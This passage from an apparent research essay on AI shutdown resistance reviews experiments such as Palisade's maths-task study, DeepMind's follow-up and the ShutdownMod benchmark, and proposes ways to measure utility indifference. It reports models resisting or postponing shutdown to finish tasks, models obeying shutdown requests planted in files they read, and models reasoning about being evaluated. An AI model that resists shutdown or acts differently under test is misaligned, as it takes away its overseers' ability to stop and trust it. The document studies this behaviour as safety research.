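Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. It would mean that a network learns nothing from training about situations it hasn't met, whereas real networks learn general features and apply them to new cases. In his example, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests would probably honour an unfamiliar one.

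Thorstad's objection seems right for language models, and it makes Krakovna and Kramar's result a poor guide to how often such models would resist shutdown. But the proof helps show what compensated shutdowns could contribute to training. The swap works only because the training data contain no information about being shut down. If training includes many shutdowns and credits each one correctly, a goal that puts no value on being shut down would have led the agent to interfere, so that goal no longer fits the data. This helps in deployment only if the network treats a real shutdown as the same sort of event, which is more likely if the training shutdowns took varied forms and did not all involve a red button.

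*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) examines how reliably an agent that does not resist shutdown in one setting will behave the same way in others. The language-model results suggest that this behaviour can be fairly fragile. For example, the models trained with DReST were close to neutral on the kind of question they were trained on, but still gave something up to influence shutdown in most of their answers on the main lottery test.

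### Resistance to finish a task

The best-known experiment on shutdown resistance comes from *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and, partway through, told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

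When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that it should comply even if doing so interfered with the task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad points out that this is a single task in which nobody could come to serious harm, and that most of the resistance remaining after these instructions came from one model.

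Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined the causes in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 episodes in each version. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's, because they counted any response other than going straight ahead with the shutdown as non-compliance, even if the model only looked around first. The model complied in these shares of episodes:

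| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing it takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The clarified instructions also removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini. Some of the improvement may have occurred simply because the new wording also specified how to comply. Gemini had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown.

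In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these cases, the reasoning also mentioned that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. They don't claim that their wording would work in other settings, and Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in the same environment.

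In the discussion under the post, a reader objected to the explanation, arguing that a model that sees shutdown as a hindrance to its task is reasoning exactly as theorists feared, even if it currently gives more weight to an explicit instruction. Developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut, and the reader expected longer training on long tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning. One of the researchers replied that protecting a task the user has just assigned is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself across all contexts. The results fit task protection and give little evidence of general self-preservation. He was less worried about task protection because developers can set the goal, and limits on it, in the prompt.

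The dispute matters less for utility indifference than it might seem. If models resist to finish their work rather than to survive, they have the problem the formula addresses, though they may have acquired it without calculating expected value.

### Shutdown requests in the middle of ordinary work

Models detect that a shutdown threat in the middle of a mathematics quiz is odd. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on recordings of ordinary agent work. It cuts a recording off at some point, adds a shutdown request, and records what the model does next.

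The researchers used 50 tasks from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified contains faults in real software for the model to repair, Terminal-Bench 2 contains tasks carried out by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains recorded conversations between developers and coding agents. Combining these 150 tasks with seven models, six wordings of the request and ten points in each recording gave 63,000 tests. The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from the trusted operator.

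Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran 300 tests per model on each of the first two sources without a named operator, a signature or a way to check one. The table gives the percentage of non-compliant responses:

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without | SWE-chat, with check |
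|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0 |

Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench was thirteen times its rate on SWE-bench, so good behaviour in one kind of work is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. The interfaces and scoring rules differed between the sources, which may explain part of the gap.

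Without the check, rates rose for six of the seven models on each benchmark. In 77% of these non-compliant responses, the model carried on with the task without saying that it would postpone or refuse.

A separate model sorted the non-compliant responses by stated reason. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (38.6%). Most of these responses came from Qwen, which seldom used the available check. The next most common was that the task took priority, at 22.0% on Terminal-Bench, 25.8% on SWE-chat and 12.0% on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, another 14.4% described the work as nearly finished, and about half gave no reason. Kimi treated a token-budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

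In 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model had already received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some of the non-compliance may be due to misunderstanding, because in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop and didn't ask for more time, yet chose the action for postponing.

These explanations are also only what the models wrote, and Biyani and colleagues don't treat them as proof of motive. But the explanations fit the idea that resistance is a by-product of learning to finish tasks.

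### Why compliance is not indifference

Operators can infer from a low rate of non-compliance that a model usually stops when they ask, but not whether it would give something up to avoid being asked.

Thorstad illustrates the difference with his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but once Thorstad has asked for it, the dog prefers to let it go. Thorstad uses this to argue that a preference for continuing need not make an agent disobedient. He adds that a request to stop is a sign that something may be going wrong, so an agent that cares about the outcome has a further reason to comply.

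This is a fair defence of obedient agents, but it doesn't cover how they behave before a shutdown request. An agent that would rather keep working may learn to avoid being asked to stop. Biyani and colleagues say that an agent would count as fully compliant in their tests if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. Utility indifference is meant to remove the motive for such manipulation.

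Conversely, an indifferent agent will not necessarily obey, so the original formula includes a second utility function that favours shutting down after someone presses the shutdown button.

Some of what looks like obedience in very compliant models may also be a readiness to follow any instruction they encounter, which operators wouldn't want. Biyani and colleagues hid a shutdown request in the files and query results that models read during a task, where a model ought to ignore it. When the models had no way to check signatures, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15. Qwen, the least compliant model on Terminal-Bench, never stopped.

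### Measuring indifference

A test of indifference has to let the agent influence its own shutdown at a price. Let $V$ be the value of its unfinished work, and suppose that some action lowers the probability of a shutdown by $\Delta p$ but loses $x$. If the agent behaves as though a shutdown would compensate it for a share $\varphi$ of $V$, the most it will give up is

$$x^*=(1-\varphi)\,\Delta p\,V.$$

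With $V=10$ and $\Delta p=0.4$, an uncompensated maximiser will sacrifice up to 4 to make the shutdown less likely. An agent that behaves as though it would receive three quarters of the value in compensation will sacrifice up to 1, and an indifferent agent will sacrifice nothing. If $\varphi$ is above 1, $x^*$ is negative, and the agent will make sacrifices to bring the shutdown about.

One value of $V$ isn't enough, because different motives can look alike at a single point. Researchers would need to vary $V$, and to include cases where the action brings a small benefit of its own:

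| Kind of agent | Most it gives up when $V=10$ | Most it gives up when $V=100$ | Accepts a gain of 1 that also makes shutdown less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompensated maximiser | 4 | 40 | Yes |
| Agent with a fixed liking for staying on | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Indifferent agent | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Agent with a rule against touching the shutdown mechanism | 0 | 0 | No |

The second row shows how a survival drive unrelated to the task would look (the 1 is arbitrary). The last column distinguishes an indifferent agent from one that follows a rule. Operators may well prefer the rule-follower, but it behaves well only in situations the rule covers.

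An agent that hasn't understood the choice could also appear indifferent. To rule this out, researchers could offer the same choices with a disk failure in place of the shutdown. A competent agent should give something up to protect its work from the disk failure. With this comparison, researchers also don't need to know how much the agent values the work. If it sacrifices up to 3.2 units to avoid the disk failure and up to 0.8 to avoid an equally likely shutdown that would destroy the same work, it behaves as though compensation covered 75% of the loss.

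Several recent studies include parts of this test. Cullen and colleagues compared larger and smaller gains from influencing a shutdown, although their models only answered written questions. The last version of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment set the value of the unfinished task to zero, and resistance disappeared, as it should if the task was the motive. In another version, the model would be wiped, which raised the stakes for the model but not for the task. That version can't reveal much, because the clarified instructions had already brought compliance to 100%.

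In ShutdownMod, non-compliance was lowest in all three settings when the request said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. That request makes the unfinished work worthless, so we would expect this result if models continue for the sake of the work. But it also withdraws the instruction to do the work, so a model that merely follows its latest instruction would respond the same way.

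A second hint is that non-compliance varied with the position of the request. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3% when the request came at the start of a recording to 1.2% when it came at the end, where more models wrote that they were nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, it was highest near the middle and lowest at the end, and for Qwen most of the decline came from fewer complaints that the request was suspicious. None of these studies lets an agent doing a real task make sacrifices of different sizes to reduce its chance of being shut down.

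Such a test would need many runs, since models that rarely interfere would produce few cases to measure. By the usual statistical formula, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 5% and 8%, at the 5% significance level, takes about 1,060 runs in each condition. Inserting the choice into recorded runs, as Biyani and colleagues do with requests, would keep this practical.

Models may also choose differently when they suspect a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment tests. OpenAI reports that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a situation was graded or overseen as capabilities training continued. Using recordings of real work, as in SWE-chat, helps somewhat. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate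 the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the shutdown exchange included, the average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave transcripts from actual use.

Researchers could use the method of Højmark and colleagues to test whether the compensation itself matters to a model. They could train one copy on documents stating that interrupted runs receive full credit, and another on documents stating that they receive none, then give both copies the same chances to influence a shutdown. If the second copy gives up more to stay on, the model's attitude to shutdown depends on the reward it expects, and therefore on whether it still believes in the compensation. If both copies behave alike, any effect of compensated training must come through the habits it reinforced.
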